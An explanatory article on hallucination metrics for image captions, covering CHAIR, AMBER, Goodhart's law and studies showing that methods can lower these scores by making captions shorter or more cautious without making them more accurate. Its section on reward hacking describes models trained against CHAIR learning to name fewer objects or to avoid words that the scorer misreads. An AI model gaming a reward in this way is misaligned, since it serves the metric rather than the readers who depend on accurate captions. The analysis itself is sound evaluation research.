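# How hallucination scores for image captions can improve while the captions stay wrong

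## Hallucination scores and why they can part from accuracy

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and writes text. Its visual encoder turns the image into numbers, and its language model turns those numbers and the user's request into words. One of the oldest tasks for these models is captioning, which means describing an image. Early captioning models produced a single short sentence, while recent chat models can produce a paragraph that describes the scene object by object.

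Image captions often mention things that the picture does not contain. A model captioning a photograph of a plate of broccoli may add a fork, because forks and plates appear together in the text it learned from. In this field, a hallucination is a statement in the output that the image contradicts or does not support. Invented objects are the best-studied kind, but *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) also lists wrong colours, counts, sizes, positions and states, and invented relations between objects. A blind reader who relies on the caption cannot notice any of these errors.

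Readers want a caption that is accurate and says what matters. Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara (2025) write in *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* that a caption should be fluent, faithful to the image and focused on its most salient parts, with a sensible balance between detail and brevity. Measuring this target directly means having a person compare every statement with the picture, which is slow and expensive, so researchers use a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for the target. The most common proxy for hallucination is CHAIR. Other scores are based on a judge model's marks for each sentence of a caption (SHR) or the captioning model's answers to yes/no questions about objects (POPE).

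A proxy can serve well as a thermometer and badly as a goal. To see why, one needs to know exactly what CHAIR counts.

### How CHAIR works

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). The scores then in use compared a model's caption with captions people had written for the same image, and a caption could share many words with those references and still mention an object that wasn't in the image. Training models on one such score, CIDEr, often increased hallucination. CHAIR instead compares the caption with a list of the objects in the image. It works in four steps.

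1. The program splits the caption into words and puts each word in the singular.
2. A synonym list maps the words to the 80 object categories of COCO, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs. "Player", for example, becomes "person". The program treats two-word compounds separately, so that "hot dog" does not count as a dog. Words that match no category drop out.
3. The program builds a list of the objects in the image from two sources: the labels that annotators gave to the regions they outlined (the segmentation labels), and the objects that people named in their own captions of the image.
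4. Any category that the caption mentions and the combined list lacks counts as hallucinated.

Both the segmentation labels and the human-written captions are necessary. COCO has a "dining table" category, but people also write "table" for coffee tables and side tables, which the segmentation labels do not cover. People also leave many objects out of their captions, and the segmentation labels supply those. When Rohrbach and colleagues used only one source, they got higher hallucination rates, which they considered wrong in practice.

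Two ratios come out of this:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

The 2018 paper opens with a photograph for which one model wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench," although there is no bench. One of the three objects the caption mentions (a person, a cell phone and a bench) is hallucinated, so its CHAIRi is 0.33. Its CHAIRs is 1 because it contains at least one hallucinated object. Another model wrote "A woman is talking on a cell phone" and scored 0 on both. The caption with the bench still had the higher CIDEr score, 0.87 compared with 0.54 for the correct one.

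CHAIRs depends heavily on how many objects a caption mentions. Suppose each mention has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. A caption with three mentions then has a 14% chance of containing an error, and a caption with twelve mentions has a 46% chance, though the model is equally reliable per mention in both. The models of 2018 wrote about nine words per caption and had CHAIRs values between 7.4% and 17.7% on the standard test images. *FADE* (2026) reports a CHAIRs of 49.8% for LLaVA-1.5, a chat model used in many studies of hallucination. These figures don't show that captioning models have become less reliable per object.

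CHAIR is still used long after the models it was first applied to. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) uses it as one of two standard benchmarks for methods meant to reduce hallucination. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, lists it under robustness and explainability in its *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, but states that it does not endorse the entries.

### Measures of what the caption covers

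Both CHAIR ratios count wrong mentions but ignore objects that a caption leaves out. Rohrbach and colleagues chose this deliberately, because a caption is a summary that nobody expects to list everything, and because earlier work had found that human judges care more about correctness than specificity. They also cited a study of visually impaired readers, some of whom preferred fuller captions and others more correct ones. The choice was reasonable for short captions, but it becomes a weakness once somebody tries to lower the score.

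Object recall fills the gap. It is the share of the objects annotated in an image that the caption mentions. Its counterpart is precision, the share of the mentioned objects that are really there, and F1 combines the two:

$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. Suppose the photograph of the woman has four annotated objects: a person, a cell phone, a handbag and a car. Four possible captions would then score as follows.

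| Caption | CHAIRi | CHAIRs | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| A woman is talking on a cell phone | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| A woman | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| A woman with a handbag talks on a cell phone beside a car | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

CHAIR gives the last three captions the same perfect score. *HaloProbe* (2026) reports F1 beside CHAIR for this reason, as a more balanced view.

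Precision equals 1 minus CHAIRi if both count the same things, but published figures do not always match this. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (2025) reports a CHAIRi of 18.8% for the unmodified LLaVA-1.5, which would imply a precision of 81.2%, but it lists precision as 68.1%. A gap like this would arise if one figure counted repeated mentions of an object and the other counted each object once. Because F1 is calculated from precision, comparing F1 values across papers requires checking how each paper counts.

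The other standard benchmark has a coverage measure built in. For AMBER, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, collected 1,004 images and had annotators record all visible objects in each, background items such as floors and carpets included. The annotations span 337 kinds of object, more than four times COCO's 80. The model receives the request "Describe this image", a language toolkit extracts the nouns from its answer, and the program keeps those that appear somewhere in AMBER's object list. Write R for the objects that remain, A for the objects annotated in that image, and H for a further set of objects that are absent from the image but that the annotators thought a model would be likely to imagine. Then:

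$$\text{CHAIR} = 1 - \frac{|R \cap A|}{|R|} \qquad \text{Cover} = \frac{|R \cap A|}{|A|} \qquad \text{Cog} = \frac{|R \cap H|}{|R|}$$

Hal is 1 for an answer whose CHAIR is above zero and 0 otherwise. AMBER averages all four metrics over the images. Among older metrics, its CHAIR corresponds to CHAIRi, Hal to CHAIRs and Cover to object recall. Cog has no older equivalent. It measures how far the objects a model invents are ones that a person might also expect in such a scene.

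The measures can disagree about which model is better. In the 2023 results, GPT-4V, then OpenAI's strongest vision model, had the lowest CHAIR of nine models at 4.6%, against 5.5% for the open model Qwen-VL. But its Hal was worse, at 30.7% against 23.6%. This is probably because GPT-4V named more of what was there, with a Cover of 67.1% against Qwen-VL's 49.4%, and more mentions led to more answers with at least one error. AMBER's headline figure, the AMBER Score, averages 1 minus CHAIR with the F1 from a set of yes/no questions and leaves out Cover.

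### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about British monetary policy, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people try to use it for control. Most people now quote Goodhart's law in a later form, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which *Line Goes Up?* (2025) applies to AI benchmarks.

Goodhart's law applies to measures that tracked their target before anyone optimized for them, and CHAIR was one. Rohrbach and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate captions from five models on 500 images. The ratings correlated at 0.28 with CIDEr alone and at 0.32 with CIDEr + (1 − CHAIRs), so CHAIR carried information about caption quality that CIDEr lacked. The gain was modest, and it came from short captions by models that nobody had tuned to do well on CHAIR.

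*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways such a regularity breaks down. It uses G for the goal and M for the metric.

- Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If M equals G plus random error, then whoever picks the highest M also picks a large error. A team that tries thirty settings and keeps the one with the lowest CHAIR will keep, in part, the one that was luckiest with the test images.
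- Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation moves into a region where the old relationship does not hold. Among ordinary captions a lower CHAIR usually means a better caption, but the lowest possible CHAIR also belongs to the caption "A woman".
- Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention changes the metric by a path that bypasses the goal. Cutting every caption off after one sentence lowers CHAIRs and leaves the model's recognition of objects as it was.
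- Adversarial Goodhart needs a second agent with goals of its own. A developer who wants a place at the top of a leaderboard could learn which words the scorer ignores and steer a model's captions towards them.

The first of these is unavoidable with any imperfect metric, as Manheim and Garrabrant point out, but it is also mild, because the winner is still likely to be better than average, only less good than its score suggests. The extremal and causal variants do more damage in captioning. The term "adversarial" should be used with some caution. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models trained against a learned score, applied the term only to a model that actively manipulates the proxy, and judged its own models too weak to do that. The captioning failures described below don't require a model to have intentions about its score.

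When the optimisation happens through training, this failure is usually called reward hacking, which means that the model raises its training reward through behaviour that does not serve the target. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write the true objective as r\* and the proxy reward as r̃, and call the difference r\* − r̃ the proxy gap. They define reward hacking as training that shifts a model towards outputs with a high r̃ while r\* falls. When CHAIR is the proxy for caption quality, the gap arises because CHAIR does not measure omissions, attributes or anything outside 80 categories. A caption can therefore get worse in all these respects without lowering r̃.

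### How a score comes under pressure

Developers optimise hallucination scores in three ways, and the strength of the pressure differs between them.

Training changes the model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the simplest form, the model learns to reproduce example captions word by word. A score enters only if the developers used it to select the examples. Preference optimisation uses the score more directly. Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*, made CHAIR itself the teacher. Their method takes an image, has the model write two answers, and runs an object detector on the image to get a list of what is there. The answer with the lower CHAIRi becomes the winner y_w, the other the loser y_l, and pairs with equal scores go in the bin. About 70,000 pairs remained for LLaVA-1.5. The model then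 trains on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

Here π_θ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy of the original model, and σ is a function that maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the winner becomes more probable and the loser less probable, relative to the original model. The constant β controls how close the new model stays to the original.

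The rule for choosing winners can favor answers that mention fewer objects. An answer that names one object correctly has a CHAIRi of 0 and beats an answer that names eight objects with one mistake, whose CHAIRi is 0.125. The results show signs of this. On AMBER, the original LLaVA-1.5 had a CHAIR of 7.6% and a Cover of 51.7%. Training with β at 0.5 lowered them to 3.8% and 48.7%, and training with β at 0.2, which lets the model move further from the original, lowered them to 3.0% and 46.6%. Compagnoni and colleagues consider this a good trade-off, and they may be right: at a β of 0.2, the share of mentions that were hallucinated fell by more than half, while coverage fell by about a tenth. But both figures fall further as the training pressure rises, as one would expect from Goodhart's law.

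Reinforcement learning applies the score to the captions the model writes during training. *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026) describes a typical step. The model writes a group of captions for one image, and a program computes a reward for each. The update makes the captions that scored better than others in the group more probable, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Because the model keeps writing new captions, it can produce high-scoring ones that no fixed set of examples would have contained, and the next update favours them. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) considers using 1 minus CHAIRi as the reward, but warns that a model can exploit it by naming fewer objects. It recommends a reward that also reflects the objects present in the image.

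Decoding interventions change how a model writes without changing its weights. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. An intervention alters those probabilities, or the internal signals that lead to them, during writing. Contrastive decoding compares the model's predictions for the real image with its predictions for a blurred or edited copy, then lowers the probability of words that remain likely without a clear view. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of such methods, also describes one that generates an image from the caption and looks for differences from the original. Other interventions strengthen the model's attention to the image or adjust its hidden states.

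Rohrbach and colleagues built an extreme version as a diagnostic tool. They gave the model the true object list and made it almost impossible for it to use words for absent objects. For one photograph, the unrestricted model had written "A cat laying on the ground with a frisbee." The animal was not a cat, but the frisbee was real. The restricted model wrote "A black and white animal laying on the ground." This caption has no hallucinated objects by CHAIR's standard and describes the animal more accurately, but it omits the frisbee. Blocking a hallucinated word changed the words that followed 47.3% of the time, so even an intervention that targets only hallucinated words can change other parts of the caption.

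The third way CHAIR can influence a decoding method is through its designers, who choose methods and settings by their benchmark results. The method itself does not usually compute CHAIR as it runs. Every method has adjustable settings, and it is common to set them differently for different models, as *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* does. *Beyond Single Models* (2025) reports results with captions capped at 64 tokens in the main text and at 512 in an appendix, and notes that the cap has a substantial effect on CHAIR. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the term "adaptive overfitting" for the general problem, in which each round of testing and tuning leaks information about the benchmark into the design, even if no test image enters the training data.

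Chance also affects these scores. *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (2026) uses 400 images. With 400 captions, a CHAIRs score near 50% has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, and the difference between two such scores from separate random samples has a standard error of about 3.5 points. *HaloProbe* takes its competitors' figures from their own papers on the ground that the conditions were comparable, but those papers used different random subsets of COCO. A lead of two or three points in such a table could easily be due to chance. Statistical tests are also rare in language-model benchmarks more broadly, according to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 of them, which also found that nearly every paper had some weakness in the link between what it measured and what it claimed to measure.

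### Three routes to a better score without a more accurate caption

The easiest way for a model to make fewer false statements is to say less, and CHAIRs falls almost automatically when captions mention fewer objects. CHAIRi is a ratio, so it falls only if the model drops wrong mentions at a higher rate than right ones. Even that doesn't prove better perception, because hallucinations are not spread evenly through a caption. Wang, Wang and colleagues found them mostly in the middle and later parts of AMBER answers, and in the nine-word captions of 2018 the hallucinated object came on average at the sixth word. A model that stops early therefore leaves out the part of the caption where errors are more likely. Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*, call this risk suppression. In *FADE*'s comparison on LLaVA-1.5, VISTA achieved the lowest CHAIRs,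 reducing it from 49.8% to 19.2%, but object recall also fell, from 80.6% to 62.6%.

A hallucination score can also fall without the captions naming fewer of the objects that are there. The method in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* cut CHAIRs from 58.6% to 48.6% while recall rose slightly, from 76.4% to 77.7%, and captions stayed nearly as long.

A model can also improve its score without shortening its captions, by making errors that the scorer does not check. For the photograph of the woman, the caption "Two men argue over a red cell phone beneath a chandelier" has a CHAIRi of 0. "Men" maps to "person", the picture contains a person and a phone, and "chandelier" is not among the 80 categories. The caption is still wrong about the number of people, their sex, the action and the light fitting. AMBER's longer list would reduce the problem for objects, but AMBER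 tests attributes and relations with yes/no questions, not by checking the caption. If training penalises only invented objects that are on the scorer's list, the reward does not stop a model from replacing invented benches with invented chandeliers.

The last way a score can improve without better captions is through the scorer's own mistakes. Wang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the language toolkit in AMBER can mistake the colour "orange" for the fruit, and that the "water" in "water bottle" may count as a hallucinated object. A model that learned to avoid both expressions would improve its score, but its descriptions would be no better, or slightly worse. A similar problem can affect Compagnoni and colleagues' training pairs. If the detector misses a real object, an answer that correctly names it can lose to one that leaves it out, and the model learns to omit something it had right.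 Repetition can also improve the score, because Compagnoni and colleagues' version of CHAIRi counts every mention. If the caption with the bench mentioned the woman twice more, its score would improve from one in three to one in five, even though the caption still included the bench.

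## Lower scores from shorter and more cautious captions

A short formula links CHAIRs to the number of objects a caption mentions. If each mention is independently wrong with probability p, a caption with n mentions escapes error with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the expected CHAIRs is

$$\text{CHAIR}_s = 1-(1-p)^n$$

At p = 0.05, captions with ten mentions have a CHAIRs of 40%, and shortening them to five mentions lowers it to 23%. The model is no better at recognizing objects, and its CHAIRi is still 5%, but a team that reported only CHAIRs could claim to have cut hallucination by more than 40%.

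The same formula gives a rough yardstick for published results. If the number of mentions keeps pace with the number of words, then shortening captions to a fraction f of their old length should by itself produce

$$\text{CHAIR}_s^{\text{new}} = 1-(1-\text{CHAIR}_s^{\text{old}})^f$$

A method that only matches this figure may have done nothing except shorten the captions. The figure is approximate because real errors cluster in some captions. *CLOSE* (Wang and Lai, 2026) counted 431 hallucinated objects in 500 captions by LLaVA-1.5. If these objects had been spread at random, about 58% of the captions would have contained at least one, but the actual share (CHAIRs) was 50%.

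### Why errors become more frequent later in a caption

A constant p is too simple, because errors can become more frequent later in a caption. In *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs*, Jo, Bae and Kim (2026) ran the unmodified LLaVA-1.5 with captions capped at 64 and then 128 tokens. CHAIRs rose from 25.2% to 56.2%. If the extra text had contained errors at the same rate as the first 64 tokens, the formula would give a CHAIRs of at most 44%. CHAIRi would have stayed the same under a constant error rate, but it rose from 8.3% to 18.3%. If the second half of a caption has as many mentions as the first, about 28% of those later mentions must be wrong.

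The same pattern appears in other models. In *Toward a Stable, Fair, and Comprehensive Evaluation of Object Hallucination*, Wei, Wang and colleagues gave twelve models 25 differently worded requests to describe the same 256 COCO images. The wording greatly affected caption length. InstructBLIP's captions averaged about 11 words for one request and about 100 for another. Within each model, average caption length and CHAIR had a roughly linear relationship across the requests, with correlations from 0.75 to 0.99 for CHAIRi and above 0.9 for CHAIRs. Wei and colleagues concluded that the wording of a request affects hallucination mainly by changing the length of the answer.

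Length is probably a stand-in for another cause, though. *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* reports two relevant experiments. One cropped each photograph to a central square with about a third of the original area and updated the annotations to match. The other put two sentences of description into the prompt and asked the model for further details. Both changes made hallucinations appear earlier in the response. This fits the explanation that the model runs out of things it can recognise but still has more caption to write. A cropped image has fewer recognisable objects, and a prompt that already describes the obvious ones leaves the model with the doubtful ones. The same hallucinated objects also tended to recur. Across five different prompts for each image, only about 30% of the hallucinated objects appeared in just one of the five responses.

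Stopping early can then improve even CHAIRi. Suppose, for example, that the first five mentions in a caption are each wrong 2% of the time and the next five 8% of the time. Full captions have a CHAIRi of 5% and a CHAIRs of 40%. If the model stops after five mentions, CHAIRi falls to 2% and CHAIRs to 10%, although the model is no better at recognising objects.

### Training a model to stop sooner

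Researchers have known for some time that shorter captions get lower hallucination scores, and at first some treated shorter captions as the cure. In *Less is More*, Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024) argued that overly detailed training captions teach models to keep writing beyond what they can detect in the image. They studied the end-of-sequence token, which ends a model's answer. The token became more probable when they obscured the image with noise, and less probable when they attached a second image that the caption did not cover. The model seemed to compare what it had written with what it could detect in the images.

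Ordinary training interferes with that signal because the loss lowers the probability of stopping at a full stop whenever the example caption continues past it. Yue and colleagues left the end-of-sequence token out of the probability calculation at those positions, so training no longer discouraged stopping there. They kept the usual loss where the example ended. The table compares their results with the length-only yardstick.

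| Model | Change in length | CHAIRs before | Length-only prediction | CHAIRs after | Object recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B | −31% | 35.4% | 26.0% | 27.0% | 64.8% → 57.1% |
| MiniGPT-v2 7B | −29% | 38.0% | 28.9% | 27.0% | 66.3% → 66.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | −21% | 50.0% | 42.2% | 40.2% | 77.1% → 75.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | −16% | 47.2% | 41.7% | 36.8% | 77.3% → 75.3% |

Shorter captions could account for all of the first model's improvement and about half of the last model's. MiniGPT-v2's captions became more than a quarter shorter but still named as many of the objects in the image, so the text they lost was evidently of little value.

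Yue and colleagues saw the problem and added two crude baselines for LLaVA-1.5, one that cut off the end of every caption and one that penalised length during generation. Both reduced hallucination, but they lost more recall than the new training did for the same reduction. Yue and colleagues call the recall lost through the new training a "beneficial compromise", arguing that the models had become less likely to guess.

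In a second experiment, caption length, CHAIRs and recall fell and rose together. Yue and colleagues trained the original LLaVA on a dataset without the 20% of examples that most discouraged the model from stopping. Average caption length fell from 57.8 to 45.5, CHAIRs from 35.4% to 27.0% and recall from 64.8% to 58.9%. Removing the 20% that least discouraged stopping instead raised length to 100.6, CHAIRs to 46.6% and recall to 68.6%. The average length of the training captions hardly changed in either case.

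### Six decoding interventions on three models

Later work has mostly moved to decoding interventions, which would not obviously shorten captions. In September 2026, Fazli and colleagues tested whether the gains from these interventions had the same source. They used two interventions based on contrastive decoding (VCD and M3ID), two that adjust attention (AGLA and CAAC) and two that edit the model's hidden states (CEI and AFTER). They applied each to LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP, all with about 7 billion parameters, and had every combination describe 500 COCO photographs and AMBER's 1,004 images. They then compared each hallucination score with the coverage of the same captions.

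On LLaVA-NeXT, methods that produced fewer hallucinations also tended to mention fewer real objects. The correlation was 0.73 between CHAIRs and object recall, and 0.70 between AMBER's Hal and Cover. But each correlation is based on only seven points, the unmodified model and the six interventions, and a 95% confidence interval around 0.73 runs from slightly below zero to 0.96. VCD raised recall from 64.7% to 69.9% and CHAIRs from 33.0% to 42.6%, and without it the correlation between the two drops to 0.47. The 0.73 therefore partly reflects a method that increased both recall and hallucinations, and doesn't show that the successful methods work by making captions more cautious.

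The same calculation on the published scores of the other two models gives correlations of 0.90 on COCO and 0.77 on AMBER for LLaVA-1.5, and 0.79 on COCO and 0.20 on AMBER for InstructBLIP. All six correlations are positive, which makes a general link between hallucination and coverage plausible, although they are not independent tests because the same interventions appear in each. They cannot show how much coverage must fall for a given reduction in hallucination, or whether a particular method is merely cautious.

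Two methods, CAAC and CEI, reduced LLaVA-NeXT's CHAIRs to 30.0% and 30.6% while keeping recall within 0.2 points of the original. Both come from Fazli's own group. The reductions of about three points are small for a test on 500 images, and neither method achieved both results on the other models. On LLaVA-1.5, CAAC lost 5 points of recall and CEI lost 11. The one exception on AMBER was AFTER, which slightly lowered LLaVA-1.5's Hal, from 31.3% to 30.3%, and raised its Cover from 48.7% to 51.4%.

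A caption can become more cautious without becoming shorter if the model uses its words for something other than naming new objects. CEI cut InstructBLIP's CHAIRs from 50.8% to 30.4% and its recall from 75.7% to 69.2%, but the captions stayed at about 102 tokens. AFTER gave LLaVA-NeXT its lowest CHAIRs, 25.8%, with captions a quarter longer than the originals that covered slightly fewer objects. Comparing captions of equal length would not detect this kind of caution.

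We can think of a model as having a fixed ability to distinguish objects that are in the image from objects that are not, and a separate confidence threshold for mentioning an object. Raising the threshold removes more wrong mentions than right ones, so CHAIRi and recall both fall. Better grounding would reduce hallucinations at the same recall, or raise recall at the same hallucination rate. Most of the results above therefore look like the effect of a higher threshold, perhaps with some improvement in grounding. Fazli and colleagues describe risk suppression as a pattern in the scores and make no claim about the mechanism inside each method.

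They also looked for side effects with MMStar, a set of 1,500 four-option questions chosen so that a model needs the image to answer them. Scores for fine-grained perception, which covers small visual details, fell in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and method. The average change across all 18 was a loss of 1.5 percentage points, and the largest loss was 6 points, for AGLA on LLaVA-NeXT. Only two combinations gained more than one point.

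The MMStar losses give a reason to doubt that lower CHAIR scores mean better vision in general, but they cannot show that caution damages perception. Each category has 250 questions, so a 6-point loss means 15 more wrong answers. The unmodified models scored between 27% and 32% on fine-grained perception, where blind guessing would score 25%, which leaves little room to detect harm. The losses also do not follow caution closely. VCD raised both hallucination and coverage on LLaVA-NeXT, yet accuracy in this category still fell.

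### Halving the caption

*Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (August 2026) shows how hard it can be to tell whether a method makes captions more accurate or just shorter, even when researchers check for this. Attention heads are the components that control how much each earlier word and each part of the image contributes to the next word. The researchers ranked the 1,024 heads of LLaVA-1.5 by how far their attention to the image dropped around hallucinated words, switched off candidates one at a time to see which affected those words, and kept 32. They then trained a small add-on for these heads and added a rule that makes object words less likely whenever the heads' attention to the image is low.

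On 400 test images, CHAIRs fell from 37.0% to 23.0% and CHAIRi from 15.6% to 9.6%. Captions shrank from 61.1 words to 29.6, and recall fell from 0.78 to 0.70. The length-only yardstick predicts a CHAIRs of 20% for captions this short, lower than the method's 23.0%. But one of the yardstick's assumptions fails here, because the new captions kept about nine tenths of the recall in half the words, so they must have named many more objects per word.

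The training data probably explain both facts. In each preference pair, the preferred answer was a COCO caption written by a person, and the rejected one was the model's own caption with a hallucination in it. COCO captions name the main objects in one short sentence. A model trained on such pairs learns to be brief as well as accurate, and the paper acknowledges this bias.

The attention rule alone left captions at about 62 words, so its effect on the scores is easier to separate from the effect of length. It lowered CHAIRs from 37.0% to 31.0%, but its effect on CHAIRi was too small to distinguish from chance. With a cap of 128 tokens, CHAIRs was 49.3% with the rule and 51.3% for the unmodified model. Most of the headline improvement came with the training step that halved the length of the captions.

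To address the length problem, the researchers repeated the comparison with caps of 64, 80 and 128 tokens. The full method reduced CHAIRs by 23% at 64 tokens and by 58% at 128. But a cap shortens only the captions that would exceed it, so the two models' captions still differed greatly in length. At the 64-token cap, the unmodified model averaged 49.5 words and the treated one 27.9.

Two rows of the published results allow a fairer comparison. With a cap of 128 tokens, the treated model wrote 43.7 words on average and had a CHAIRs of 21.5%. With a cap of 64, the unmodified model wrote 49.5 words and had a CHAIRs of 28.0%. By the yardstick, the remaining difference in length accounts for nearly 3 of those 6.5 points, which leaves a gain of under 4 points, compared with almost 30 when both models have a 128-token cap. The comparison is imperfect because the 64-token cap cuts off many of the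 unmodified model's captions mid-description, but it suggests that the improvement at equal length is small and possibly absent.

The study also trained the same kind of add-on on 32 randomly chosen heads from the same layers. On 200 images, this left CHAIRs at 40.0%, while the add-on for the selected heads brought it down to 10.0%. The choice of heads clearly matters, but the control cannot show whether this is because the selected heads tie words to the image or because they influence how long the model writes.

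### Scoring captions at equal length

If length distorts comparisons, one reply is to take it out of them. Wei and colleagues turned their straight lines into a scoring method called LeHaCE. For each model they fit

$$\text{CHAIR}(\ell) = \beta\ell + \alpha$$

where ℓ is the average caption length in words, and read off the score at a chosen length. They also report the slope β, which measures how quickly hallucination grows as captions get longer.

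Caption length can reverse the ranking of two models. At 20 words, InstructBLIP had the lowest CHAIRs of the twelve models on COCO, at 5.6%, compared with 14.5% for LLaVA. At 80 words, InstructBLIP scored 37.5% and LLaVA 32.0%. InstructBLIP's score rose by 0.53 percentage points per added word and LLaVA's by 0.29, so the two were equal at about 57 words. A single score for each model, averaged over the lengths it happened to produce, would hide this reversal.

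LeHaCE needs at least four requests per model, because a line fitted to only three is unreliable. With four or more, it gave steadier CHAIRs values than plain averaging for all twelve models. Wei and colleagues used it to compare models, but it would work equally well for comparing decoding methods. A researcher could fit the line for the unmodified model and check whether the modified one falls below it. This would answer the question about the attention-head study better than token caps can.

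A simpler approach is to cut all captions at the same point. *Rethinking Visual Neglect* (Wu, Zhang and Song, May 2026) did this for CAS, a method that adds two small correction signals to four of the model's middle layers. The signals adjust how much the model relies on the image when the image conflicts with the text or with what the model learned in training. The first pair of columns below gives CHAIRs for full captions, and the second pair for only the first 64 tokens.

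| Model | Full, original | Full, CAS | First 64, original | First 64, CAS | F1 in first 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 57.6% | 35.8% | 43.4% | 30.8% | 74.8 → 75.1 |
| Shikra | 61.0% | 44.0% | 41.8% | 32.0% | 70.9 → 74.1 |
| Qwen-VL | 50.8% | 38.0% | 30.4% | 28.4% | 73.8 → 74.8 |
| InstructBLIP | 52.6% | 36.0% | 38.6% | 28.2% | 73.3 → 73.3 |

For three of the models, most of the gain remains and F1 is level or better, which is good evidence that lower CHAIR scores don't always come from saying less. For Qwen-VL, almost all of CAS's benefit was in the later text. Its improvement shrinks from 12.8 points to 2, which could be due to chance with 500 images, and its CHAIRi in the first 64 tokens is slightly worse than before, at 9.95% against 9.80%.

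Cutting captions at 64 tokens does not make them equally long if some end earlier, and it ignores whatever the model would have said next. Wu and colleagues scored the whole answer on AMBER, and coverage there was lower with CAS in all four models, by 0.9 to 3.1 points. The captions were therefore still somewhat more cautious with CAS, although hallucination fell by much more. On LLaVA-1.5, the share of answers with a hallucination dropped from 31.1% to 17.2%, while coverage dropped from 49.4% to 46.7%.

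Comparing captions of equal length can also mislead, because a long caption may describe no more than a short one. In an example from Wu and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 with PAI, a method that strengthens attention to the image, captions a picture of a pair of scissors by repeating the same sentence about scissors on a table.

### Refusing doubtful objects

CLOSE, from November 2026, lets the user set how cautious the captions are. When the model is about to mention a new object, the system pauses and prompts the same model to check whether that object is in the image. It combines the answer with a second signal from the model's hidden states and ranks the mention against earlier ones by risk. The user chooses a refusal rate q, say 20%. If a mention falls among the riskiest 20%, the system goes back to just before the word, bans it and resumes the caption.

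Wang and Lai published results at several refusal rates. The table shows all of them for 500 COCO images, with each object counted once per caption.

| Model and refusal rate | CHAIRs | F1 | Tokens | Real objects named | Hallucinated objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, original | 50.0% | 82.9 | 117.9 | 1,232 | 431 |
| 20% | 29.2% | 84.8 | 113.2 | 1,198 | 183 |
| 30% | 16.2% | 82.0 | 109.3 | 1,103 | 92 |
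| 40% | 6.6% | 76.8 | 102.0 | 970 | 35 |
| 50% | 3.6% | 69.6 | 95.7 | 826 | 19 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, original | 57.8% | 84.2 | 402.3 | 1,212 | 440 |
| 20% | 31.8% | 84.7 | 400.4 | 1,173 | 192 |
| 28% | 27.8% | 82.5 | 399.3 | 1,113 | 160 |
| 35% | 24.4% | 78.9 | 391.6 | 1,027 | 137 |

Wang and Lai argue that shorter captions do not explain the drop in hallucination, and the token counts support them. At a refusal rate of 20%, LLaVA-1.5's captions were only 4% shorter. The estimated CHAIRs based on length alone is about 49%, but the actual figure was 29.2%. Even at a refusal rate of 50%, where captions were 19% shorter, the estimate is about 43%.

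But the captions at 50% name a third fewer real objects in nearly the same number of words. CEI and AFTER show a weaker form of the same pattern. A gain that does not come from shorter captions can still come from more cautious ones that name fewer objects.

The case for a real improvement is much stronger at 20%. LLaVA-1.5 lost a net 34 real objects and 248 hallucinated ones, and F1 rose. The system could do this because the models already had information that they failed to use while writing. When asked directly, they answered no for between 44% and 62% of the objects they had hallucinated. Using this information makes a caption more accurate without any improvement in the visual encoder.

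Another comparison varied the judge while holding the refusal rate at 20%. With the hidden-state signal alone, LLaVA-1.5's captions contained 1,151 real objects and 223 hallucinated ones. With the direct question alone, they contained 1,176 real and 210 hallucinated objects, and with both, 1,198 and 183. Combining the two therefore gave more real objects and fewer hallucinated ones than using either alone, which a higher threshold by itself could not achieve. The AMBER results were similar. At the 20% refusal rate, CHAIR fell from 7.7% to 2.2%, while Cover fell only from 51.7% to 50.3%.

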